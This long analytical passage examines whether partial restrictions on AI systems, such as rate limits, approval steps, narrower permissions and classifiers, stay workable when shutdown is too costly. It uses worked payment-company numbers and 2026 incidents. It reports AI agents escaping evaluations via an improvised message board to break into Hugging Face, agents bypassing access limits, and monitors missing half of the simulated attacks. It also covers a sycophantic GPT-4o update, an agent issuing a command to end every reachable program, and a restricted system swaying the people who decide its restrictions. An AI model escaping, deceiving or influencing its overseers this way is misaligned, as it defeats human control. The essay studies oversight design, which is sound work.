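If the payments company requires approval for every payment, its thirty staff can review 12,000 of the 20,000 requests a day, spending 72 seconds on each. The other 8,000 are late, which costs $16,000, and the 12,000 include 24 wrong payments. If the staff catch a share *c* of these,

**daily loss = $16,000 + $12,000 × (1 − c)**

If the staff caught 13.6% of the errors, they would catch about three of the 24. This rate is only illustrative, since it comes from testers approving computer commands, not clerks checking invoices. The company would avoid about 19 of its usual 40 errors a day, but it would avoid 16 of those only because the agent processes fewer payments. The total loss would be about $26,400, compared with $20,000 if the company left the faulty agent alone. The approval rule would save money only if the staff caught more than two thirds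 of the errors.

If the company capped the agent at 12,000 payments a day without any review, it would lose $28,000 a day. Thirty reviewers therefore reduce the daily loss by only about $1,600, or $54 each. The company would do better to have them process 3,000 payments by hand, as in the earlier example, which would reduce the loss to $17,000 if they made no mistakes.

Fatigue could make the result worse. A clerk who spends 72 seconds on each payment finishes the fiftieth after an hour. If clerks caught 17% of the errors among their first 50 payments and 5% among the other 350, they would catch an average of 6.5% over the day, or fewer than two of the 24 errors.

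### Designs that the evidence favours

The simplest improvement is to require approval only for the actions most likely to do harm. Payments to new accounts cause $16,000 of the $20,000 in daily losses, and the thirty clerks could review all 2,000 of them the same day, at about seven minutes each.

| Share of errors caught | Daily loss if staff approve every payment | Daily loss if staff approve only payments to new accounts |
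|---|---|---|
| 0% | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 13.6% | $26,400 | $17,800 |
| 50% | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| 90% | $17,200 | $5,600 |
| 100% | $16,000 | $4,000 |

Reviewing only new accounts is cheaper at every catch rate. Even careless review reduces the loss slightly, because no payment has to wait a day for it. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, makes a similar argument about banks in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would choose which actions need human review based on the value at risk, the effect on customers, reversibility and uncertainty. MongoDB sells software to companies that build agents, but the arithmetic here supports his argument.

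Software can also choose which payments people see. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. If a filter for payments happened to have the same error rates, the thirty staff could review its output in either of two ways:

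| What the staff review | Payments flagged a day | Wrong payments among them | Flagged payments per clerk | Wrong payments missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first stage flags | about 1,730 | 37 | 58 | 3 |
| Only what both stages flag | about 110 | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The first option gives the clerks four more wrong payments to find, along with 1,600 more harmless ones. Only about one flagged payment in 46 would be wrong, compared with nearly three in ten when both stages are used, so clerks might come to assume every flag is a false alarm. If they caught 90% of the errors in the shorter list, they would need to catch at least 80% in the longer one to find as many. Given how quickly Anthropic's testers lost attention, the shorter list seems safer for $500 mistakes. For an action that could ruin the company, it would make sense to use the longer list and employ enough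 people to read it carefully.

With only four flagged payments a day, each clerk has time to investigate, as Demir did. The screen should show the invoice, the order and the supplier's earlier bank details, and for a large payment the clerk should telephone the supplier on a number from the company's own records. The screen can withhold the agent's argument for the payment until the clerk has decided. Anthropic's classifier got worse at recognising actions that went too far when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. People may respond differently, but the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were also easier to mislead when the model gave long arguments.

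For long tasks, the company could have a manager approve a plan each morning listing the day's suppliers, accounts and amounts, and have software send any payment not on the list to a clerk. People seem to read plans more closely than single prompts, and the software would catch departures from the plan however many payments it checked. The manager could still approve a list that included a forged invoice, so payments to new accounts would need a separate check.

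None of these designs helps with an error the filter misses, because no clerk sees it. Staff could check 100 randomly chosen unflagged payments a day, but with seven errors among nearly 20,000 payments, even perfect reviewers would find only about one a month. Planting known errors, as in the test for advisory mode, would give faster results. If the company planted them before the filter ran, it could count separately how many the filter missed and how many the clerks approved.

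## How quickly a restriction takes effect, and what must exist beforehand

If a company decides that clerks must review every payment to a new account, its agent goes on making bad payments until the rule is working. Time to effect has four stages, and a fifth shows whether the restriction really holds:

1. **Detection.** Someone recognises the trouble. For example, a supplier complains about a missing payment, and a clerk finds that the agent sent the money to a forged account.
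2. **Decision.** Someone with the authority to do so chooses a restriction.
3. **Transmission.** The decision reaches everyone who has to carry it out, such as the bank and the engineer who manages the agent's credentials.
4. **Binding.** The restriction starts to stop the actions it is meant to stop. If the bank can't cancel a credential early, this may take until the credential expires.
5. **Confirmation.** The company submits a harmless payment to a new account and checks that the bank refuses it.

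Suppose the payments company takes five days to detect the problem with new accounts, four hours to decide to remove that permission, one hour to tell the bank and eight hours to wait for the old credential to expire. The company loses about $667 an hour on these payments, or about $88,700 before the restriction takes effect. Halving the last three stages would save $4,300, while halving detection time would save $40,000.

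Skipping confirmation could also be expensive. If a helper agent with a copy of the credential handles a quarter of the payments to new accounts, the company keeps losing $4,000 a day while its managers believe the problem is over.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May and also saw an agent using a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reported that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June. Responders had traced the alert to agents that were using the improvised board to move through the network.

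On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. It then restarted the evaluations, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

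Slow detection explains only part of this delay. Information from the team that saw the agents in May never reached the leaders of the July response, who didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The responders in June knew about the board and decided against stopping. OpenAI acted in July, but resumed the evaluations without establishing that the agents could no longer get out.

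OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, before making the estimate, so an unfamiliar problem might take longer to spot.

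Monitors may miss some problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. When a monitor misses an attack, someone else has to notice it before anyone can decide how to respond. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert.

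### The 30-minute rule

After the attack, OpenAI set a time limit on the decision stage. Under OpenAI's wording, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity themselves unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. CyberScoop instead reports that staff are alerted within 30 minutes and that unresolved problems pause the work automatically. OpenAI also said it would make clearer who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems is still a goal.

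The rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. In June, the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running. The alert was real, so the rule would have stopped the evaluation if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

The September training run described earlier should have stopped, but it continued for about two and a half hours after OpenAI's monitoring flagged it. Perhaps nobody was paged, the alert didn't count as severe, or the responders missed the deadline. The rule was less than a month old at the time.

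A 30-minute deadline for a restriction to take effect may be too long or unnecessarily strict, depending on the system. If Knight Capital's losses accrued at a steady rate, its faulty software lost at least $220 million in the first 30 minutes, so a trading firm needs an automatic limit that acts before anyone reads an alert.

The payments company could also pause first and investigate afterwards. Thirty minutes of faulty operation costs it about $417, while an hour's pause in the morning costs almost nothing because the agent can clear the backlog the same day. A help desk cannot catch up this way, because a customer who gets no answer for an hour has probably left.

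A false alarm also disrupts less if responders can stop a small part of the system. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft, which has an interest in promoting the product, claims that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

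### GPT-4o in April 2025

A provider can use a quick, weak measure while it prepares a slower, stronger one. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

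The new instructions came two to three days after the release, and the rollback started within about a day after that. By 2 May, users had an earlier version. OpenAI said the instructions reduced much of the harm quickly, but it didn't treat them as a sufficient fix.

Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that, before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Counted from the testers' warning, the restriction took more than three days to take effect.

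OpenAI could act over a weekend because it still had the previous model and could change the instructions without retraining. If it had deleted that model, or if every earlier version had shared the fault, new instructions might have been the only measure available for weeks.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The timing of the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is unusually well documented, because several companies in the chain posted notices. Anthropic received the US Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

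| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the letter | |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is revoking access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports failing requests | 11 h 4 min |
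| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations | 14 days |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 19 days |

The notices come from four tracking pages: IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The IsDown and Pulsetic times in the table are assumed to be in UTC like the others, which seems likely but isn't certain. All the times are for announcements, and the models may have stopped working earlier. Netlify's customers, for example, could have been getting errors for hours before it posted a notice.

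Even so, the sequence shows how a restriction passes from one company to the next. Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access for customers who reached the models through Amazon's cloud. Notion then had to change its own product, switching customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. An operator with no way to switch models might have learned of the order from its own error messages on Saturday morning.

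The table doesn't cover detection or most of the decision stage. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of what came before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter contained no details. Anthropic later identified Amazon's researchers as the source of the report.

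### Why a partial order became a full withdrawal

Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Suppose a provider has a million users, 400,000 of whom connect from US addresses, and the order excludes 5% of those 400,000. If the provider blocked every foreign address, it would cut off 600,000 people and still serve 20,000 whom it had to exclude.

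Requests from other companies' software are even harder to check, because they arrive with the operator's key and usually show nothing about who typed the question. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that checking logins would miss internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass requests to the model. A US customer's foreign employees and contractors may use any of these.

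Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and it suspended their access too. It presumably knew which organisations they were, but that was not enough, because the order concerned the nationality of the people using the model within them.

If Anthropic had checked identity documents in advance, it could have kept the chatbot running for verified US citizens and permanent residents. To keep other companies' products running, it would have needed those companies to verify their own users and mark which requests came from eligible ones. A US defence contractor might have managed that. Notion would have had to know the nationality of everyone in each customer's workspace, so its customers would probably have lost Fable 5 anyway.

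Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Verifying them would create a store of passports that would attract thieves. Verification also wouldn't have done much about the bypass, which works the same way for an American as for anyone else, and a foreign attacker could get around it by using an American's stolen account.

Restricting certain requests, as the classifier that ended the suspension did, would have avoided the question of nationality. Anthropic didn't have that classifier on 12 June, but it could perhaps have set much stricter thresholds on its existing classifiers for the weekend. We don't know whether the government would have accepted this, and the order, which excluded people by nationality, did not allow for it.

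Access returned in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations, all of which operate or defend critical infrastructure, regained Mythos 5 after 26 June. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) says Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations when Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July. The government and Anthropic did reach a partial restriction, but they needed two weeks to agree on the first list of organisations.

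### Conditions for return

People may hesitate to impose a restriction if they don't know how it will end. OpenAI described one route back in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. When the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted, OpenAI paused access and then did the following:

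1. It turned the failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and that can pause a session and alert the user.
4. It replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards.
5. It restored limited access, kept monitoring, and gradually reduced unnecessary interruptions.

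In the replay, the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. It didn't say how long the pause lasted.

OpenAI set the conditions and decided whether the model had met them. One action it classed as minor was a command to end every program the model could reach on a machine. The command timed out before it could run, but the failure looks more serious when judged by what the command might have done. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, so the arrangement shares some of the weaknesses of an approval step.

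The conditions also applied to only one use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in evaluations without comparable monitoring. A company that fixes a fault in one part of its operations should check for it elsewhere before considering the problem solved.

The payments company could set a numerical condition. Suppose it repairs the agent, then lets it make 200 payments a day to new accounts, with a clerk checking each one afterwards. Five days should produce about 16 wrong payments at the old error rate of 1.6%, but only about two at 0.2%, a difference that would be easy to see. If the repair had done nothing, the trial would cost at most about $1,600 a day. If the company writes the condition down before the incident, nobody has to negotiate it while customers are complaining.

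### Who may order a restriction

An engineer may be able to slow a system within a minute but need hours to find out whether she is allowed to. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers settle this in advance by naming the decision-makers, setting the conditions that trigger a restriction, and writing deployment corrections into customer contracts as permitted actions. Without such a clause, a provider that has promised a hospital uninterrupted service might breach its contract by capping the hospital's requests. A useful clause would list the permitted measures, the notice the customer gets, and the fallback.

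Article 20 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. The legal category "high-risk" includes systems for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that pays suppliers. The EU has postponed the duty until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

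The European Commission's power over general-purpose models under Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses a request can be fined. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. This could produce a better-targeted restriction than the June order did, but it would probably take more than a few hours. The power also concerns models on the market, so it may not reach internal ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about Europe's reporting rules, which may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack.

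The US government acted faster because it used export control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Rozenshtein explains that such a letter binds immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to.

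It isn't clear that the law covers access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code, so the provider has not "released" the technology. Commerce could reply that people can train a rival model on enough of those answers. Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but its order applied to all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face, though he doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export.

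These doubts didn't delay the suspension, because Anthropic complied first and objected publicly. A company sued over the order on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Skipping consultation and review shortens the decision stage, but it also removes two chances to ask how Anthropic would check nationality.

US states have less direct power over AI models. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and doesn't appear to let an official order a restriction. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. A state can act faster when a system already needs the state's permission to operate. California, for example, suspended the permits that Cruise needed to run its driverless cars legally.

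### Preparing the five measures

Operators can impose a rate limit without diagnosing the problem, so detecting the problem is usually the slowest stage. The payments company needs a limiter already in place between the incoming requests and the agent. Otherwise, programmers would have to write and test one during the incident.

When a company reduces capability, deciding to do so may take longer than making the change. The company can switch to an older model in minutes if that model is still running and has enough capacity, but someone must first decide whether its extra mistakes are acceptable. Repeating the test on old requests every few months would let the company decide this in advance. A provider that needs a new classifier must wait much longer, as the return of Fable 5 showed.

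Removing a tool permission is often quick, but confirming the removal takes longer. Besides separate, short-lived credentials, the company needs a test payment ready to send and a record of every agent that holds a copy of the credentials. OpenAI's failed repair in early July shows that a fix can fail when a company closes only the routes it knows about and restarts too soon.

Switching the agent to advisory mode removes its bank credential within minutes, but the work then goes undone until people can take it over. There must be enough clerks, and they need their own bank logins and enough practice to recognise a forged invoice. If the company discovers during an incident that it needs seventy more people, it may wait months for them.

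An approval step can also formally take effect before reviewers are ready. The company needs a review screen, a way to cancel standing permissions, and trained reviewers on duty whenever the agent runs.

The rough estimates below assume these preparations are in place and measure time from the decision to restrict. The documented times come from the incidents described above and cover different stages, so they are not directly comparable.

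| Measure | Slowest stage | Estimated time from decision to binding | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Detection | Minutes | None |
| Capability reduction | Decision | Minutes to hours | GPT-4o: two to three days from release to new instructions, with the rollback starting on the third day. Fable 5: 18 days from the order to the end of controls, after a new classifier |
| Narrower tool permissions | Confirmation | Minutes, or until the credential expires | None for a single tool. OpenAI, September 2026: about two and a half hours to cancel a whole run by hand |
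| Advisory mode | Binding | Minutes to remove the credential, a day or more to organise the clerks | None |
| Approval steps | Binding | Hours to a day | None |
| Shutdown, for comparison | Transmission | Minutes to hours | Fable 5: first public notice about three and a half hours after the order |

Three of the five partial measures have no documented time to take effect, while shutdown has one of the clearest. Companies post a notice when a service becomes unavailable, but they rarely publish exactly when they lowered a cap or added a reviewer. An operator can measure its own times with a drill. For example, on a quiet morning, the payments company could tell the engineer on duty to stop payments to new accounts, then measure the time until the bank refuses a test payment.

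## Do partial measures stay usable when shutdown is too costly?

An engineer may be able to restrict a system within minutes, but somebody still has to be willing to give the order. The usual reason for thinking that people will restrict a system they would never dare to shut down is an argument in five steps:

1. Once enough people depend on a system, shutting it down costs so much that those in charge won't do it.
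2. A partial measure keeps most of what people depend on.
3. It removes enough of the harm to be worth imposing.
4. The system stays within the restriction.
5. Partial measures therefore preserve human control over systems that nobody can shut down any longer.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They expect providers to find it hard to restrict access to a model that others depend on, and they propose a graded set of restrictions partly to "lower the barrier" to acting as a precaution. But their set includes shutdown, so they don't claim that partial measures could replace it.

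### Shutdown may come too late rather than never

People do sometimes shut down systems that others depend on. The US government's order of June 2026 took a widely used model away from everyone within hours, although users could still fall back on an older model. Whether a shutdown does too much damage depends on the harm it would prevent, and if that harm is large and obvious enough, almost any shutdown is justified.

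The cost of a shutdown is certain and starts at once, while the harm it would prevent is often still in dispute. Suppose the payments company has no staff left to do the work by hand, and its managers suspect a flaw that could cost $1 million this week through payments to new accounts. A week's shutdown would cost $280,000 in late payments. Leaving aside the agent's ordinary errors, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the managers put the chance of the loss above 28%. Removing the agent's permission to pay new accounts would delay 2,000 payments a day and cost $28,000 over the week, so it is worthwhile if they put that chance above 2.8%.

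On the first morning, with only two odd payments to look at, the managers may well believe the chance is 5% but not that it is 30%. The best reason for having partial measures seems to be that they let people act on a weak suspicion, whereas a shutdown has to wait for strong evidence, which may be the damage itself.

In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to make it undesirable or too difficult to limit where certain AI systems operate, what they can reach and what they may do. This goes further than the premise that shutdown can become too costly, and it weakens the case for relying on partial measures instead, because those limits are themselves partial measures. If the pressure that rules out shutdown grows for long enough, it could rule out the milder restrictions too, starting with the most costly.

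### When people need the very thing a restriction removes

People may depend on exactly what a targeted restriction takes away, although O'Brien and colleagues expect such a restriction to spare most users. For example, a shop may use an agent that decides within two seconds whether a card payment is fraudulent, while the customer waits at the till. Adding an approval step would make the customer wait for minutes, so the agent would be no more useful to the shop than if it were shut down.

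Counting actions can also make a restriction look milder than it is. If a job takes an agent 20 actions and a restriction blocks a random 5% of actions, 95% of actions still go through, but only about 36% of jobs finish without a blocked step (0.95^20). If the restriction instead blocks one tool that every job needs once, no jobs finish. People could do the blocked steps, but only if the operator still has staff who know how.

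The operator could choose a different measure. The fraud agent could keep its speed and autonomy but lose the power to approve payments above $500, which the bank would then confirm by telephone. This works if the worst harm comes from large payments and most customers make small ones. It wouldn't work for a trading agent whose speed both earns its money and causes its damage. An operator can look for this problem in advance by listing what users need from the system and what could go wrong with it. If the needs and the risks depend on the same property, the operator should not count on a partial measure.

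### Harm with no single source

Removing enough of the harm is easiest when someone knows its source. O'Brien and colleagues propose matching the restriction to the threat, for example by capping the number of outputs to slow misinformation. The payments company spent days searching for a faulty permission, and it assumed that the harm had a single source.

AI systems may cause some harm even when they do their jobs correctly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden leap in AI or any plot by AI systems. Companies currently need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to serve people to some extent, even where no law or vote forces them to. If AI does the work instead, that need weakens, and institutions could drift away from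 what people want even if each AI system follows its instructions.

On a small scale, the payments agent might pay tidy electronic invoices at once and delay untidy ones with queries. Small suppliers would wait longer for their money, and some would give up and leave the business to large competitors. The agent would have made no wrong payments, and no single tool would have caused the harm. The company could reduce the agent's share of the work, but if the harm is proportional to use, a uniform cut is never better than both full operation and shutdown.

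The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, offers two replies. First, handing decisions to AI may be good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what they want, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Second, a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. For example, once the payments company noticed what was happening to small suppliers, it could tell the agent to pay everyone in order of due date. That would be a repair, though, and would make a restriction unnecessary.

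The second reply depends on somebody noticing that human influence is shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Such figures could show a decline in human influence, but not at what level to intervene or which of a million ordinary systems to restrict. Partial measures seem much better suited to faults and misuse than to this kind of gradual decline.

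### A system that works around its restriction

Stix and colleagues largely accept that access restrictions hold for present systems. They tell operators to consider the setting as well as tools and permissions. A setting is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and if complexity or lack of time could let it spread before anyone reacts. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research. They would reject AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards, so no partial measure would be enough in those cases.

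They doubt that restrictions will hold indefinitely. They worry about a "state of vulnerability", in which a very capable system has, or could get for itself, all the access it needs to cause a catastrophe. People might create this state by granting permissions one at a time, each for a good commercial reason. Or the system might create it by exploiting gaps in its restrictions or persuading people to give it more access. A catastrophe would then need only a trigger, which might be misalignment, where the system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or a plain malfunction. As an example of a malfunction, they mention that some older GPT models, when asked about one rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead.

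Several companies and a government institute reported in 2026 that AI agents had bypassed limits on their access, mostly while working on tasks people had given them.

Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in a state of vulnerability will very probably face a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that the trigger will never come. Any constant risk above zero leads to the same conclusion over a long enough period, so the size of the risk matters, as does whether safeguards can keep lowering it. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of a disaster within fifty years would be about 39%, and at 0.1% a year it would be about 5%. The *Playbook* doesn't estimate the risk.

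They propose keeping the danger in "perennial suspension" with several layers of protection: threat modelling, testing, limits on what the system can affect, monitoring, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They add that any change in a system's abilities, tools or setting changes the risk. Restoring a permission after an incident is such a change, so the operator should reassess the system rather than assume it has returned to its earlier state.

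Unlike a system that has been shut down, a restricted system may still be able to influence the people who decide whether to lift the restriction. If the payments agent can no longer pay anyone but still writes a daily report, it can fill the report with the problems caused by late payments. An agent told to keep suppliers happy might do this without intending to sway the decision. The company can reduce this influence by having managers decide from bank records and supplier complaints, and by keeping the agent's reports out of the meeting.

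### Half-measures that last too long, or not long enough

Even if a restriction works, it may become an excuse never to shut the system down. In the best case, stopping the agent from paying new accounts cuts the company's loss from $20,000 a day to $4,000. That no longer feels like an emergency, but it comes to $1.46 million a year, and the managers have lost their main reason to replace the agent. Herrmann argues more generally that if people have to intervene repeatedly, they should reconfigure or replace the system.

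The opposite danger is that people lift a restriction too early. Its drawbacks are easy to see, but the accidents it prevents don't appear in any record, so it looks less necessary the better it works. A short trial without the restriction may not show that lifting it is safe. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each day, there is a 74% chance that 30 days will pass without one. That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 days. The five-day trial described earlier worked because $500 mistakes are common. For rare disasters, the company needs evidence that someone has found and removed the cause before it lifts the restriction.

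An end date could help with both problems, depending on what happens if the date arrives and nobody has made a decision:

| Default on the end date | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation resumes | Nobody can forget to lift the restriction | The fault may still be there |
| The restriction continues | The protection stays in place | A temporary measure becomes permanent |
| The system shuts down | Someone has to make a decision | Managers may extend the date every time |

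Herrmann's interventions end automatically so that users can't forget to switch back. This makes sense when a driver pauses a parking manoeuvre to let children pass, because the reason for stopping is soon gone, but a software fault doesn't go away just because a month has passed. When a partial measure for a serious fault expires, shutdown is a better default than a return to full operation. Anyone who extends the measure should have to give a reason in writing, and more than, say, two extensions should require approval from outside the team.

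The company also needs to know when to move from the restriction to a shutdown. With thirty staff, a shutdown costs it $34,000 a day, so on cost alone it should wait until the restricted agent makes 68 wrong payments a day, compared with eight now. But even one payment to a new account after the agent has lost that permission could trigger a shutdown much sooner, because it would show that the restriction isn't working and that the eight mistakes a day are no longer a guide to what might happen next.

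According to the first premise, those in charge won't shut down a system that nobody can do without. Keeping shutdown ready as the next step is then an empty threat, and everyone involved will know it. It works only if the company uses the time under restriction to make shutdown less disruptive, by hiring staff or connecting a second system. Otherwise the company will depend on the system just as much when the restriction ends.

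### A thousand companies with the same agent

If thousands of organisations use similar agents, any one that restricts its own may lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind rivals that hand more control to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete.

This could defeat a restriction that would benefit everyone. Suppose a thousand companies have payment agents with the same fault. Each agent does $20,000 of damage a day, but this time only a quarter falls on its own company and the rest falls on the others, because the stolen money pays for further fraud. Restricting an agent removes 80% of the damage it does and costs its company $2,000 a day in slower work. A company whose agent is slower than its rivals' also loses $6,000 a day in business, and one whose agent is faster gains $6,000. The table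 shows each company's daily gain or loss compared with when no company restricts its agent.

| | The others restrict their agents | The others don't |
|---|---|---|
| This company restricts its agent | +$14,000 | −$4,000 |
| This company doesn't | +$18,000 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a company is $4,000 a day better off without the restriction. But if they all go without it, each is $14,000 a day worse off than if they had all adopted it. Without the competition for customers, each company would restrict its own agent, since doing so would cost $2,000 and avoid $4,000 of its own losses.

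According to the Alignment Forum notes, competition probably would not be this destructive among those who matter most. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their repeated dealings make cooperation easier to sustain, and governments can regulate the companies. AI could also help them negotiate and warn them where they were heading. The notes describe power concentrating in a small group of people as much more likely than everyone losing it.

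The numbers above support the point about small groups. If there were only two companies and one secretly lifted its restriction, it would gain an extra $4,000 a day. If the other noticed after ten days and lifted its own restriction in response, the first would have made $40,000 by cheating, but would lose that within three days at $14,000 a day. With a thousand companies, nobody may notice one cheat, and anyone who retaliated would also hurt the 998 that had kept to the agreement. The reply is therefore more convincing for the providers of AI models than for the operators who use them. The notes' attempt at the strongest version of the threat involves about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their models, which is much closer to the case in the table.

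Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the trend. If customers came to distrust unrestricted agents, for instance, a company that restricted its own would gain business, and the $6,000 in the example would change sign.

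The criticism is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use the money to influence politics and public opinion, so the institutions that are supposed to correct one another could fail together. Jedlička also lists lock-in and emotional attachment among the social forces that previous scenarios neglect, and both would make a restriction harder to impose. He shows that futures other than a steady decline are possible, but he does not show that resistance would come in time or that people would demand useful restrictions.

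### Fallbacks that nobody wants to pay for

A company can restrict its agent at less cost if it has kept people who can take over part of the work. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task, which may be years before it does. A company may therefore have started to lose this fallback before it deploys the agent.

Keeping a fallback can also lose a single company money. The payments company needs twenty clerks to take over payments to new accounts. At $300 a day each, they cost $6,000 a day all year round, but they save the company only $4,000 a day in delays, and only during an incident. The company would keep them only if they had other useful work, a law required it, or it feared a much larger loss. Kulveit and colleagues mention taxing revenue from AI to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Such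 a subsidy could pay for a fallback that a company wouldn't keep on its own.

Companies could also share fallback staff, which protects well against local mistakes but poorly against a fault in a model many of them use. Suppose ten companies each have an incident on 5% of days, independently of one another, and each then needs twenty clerks. Forty clerks, a fifth of what the companies would need separately, can serve two companies at once, and more than two would need help on only about 1% of days. But if all ten use the same model and the model is at fault, they will all need clerks on the same morning, and eight will get none.

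### Rehearsals

Rehearsals can show whether a fallback works or is missing, though someone still has to pay for the fallback itself. Other industries have some experience with such rehearsals. The video service Netflix runs software called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, and it later began to rehearse the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. When a fault disrupted one of those regions for several hours in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited its rehearsals. This is the company's own account, and it also had spare capacity in other regions.

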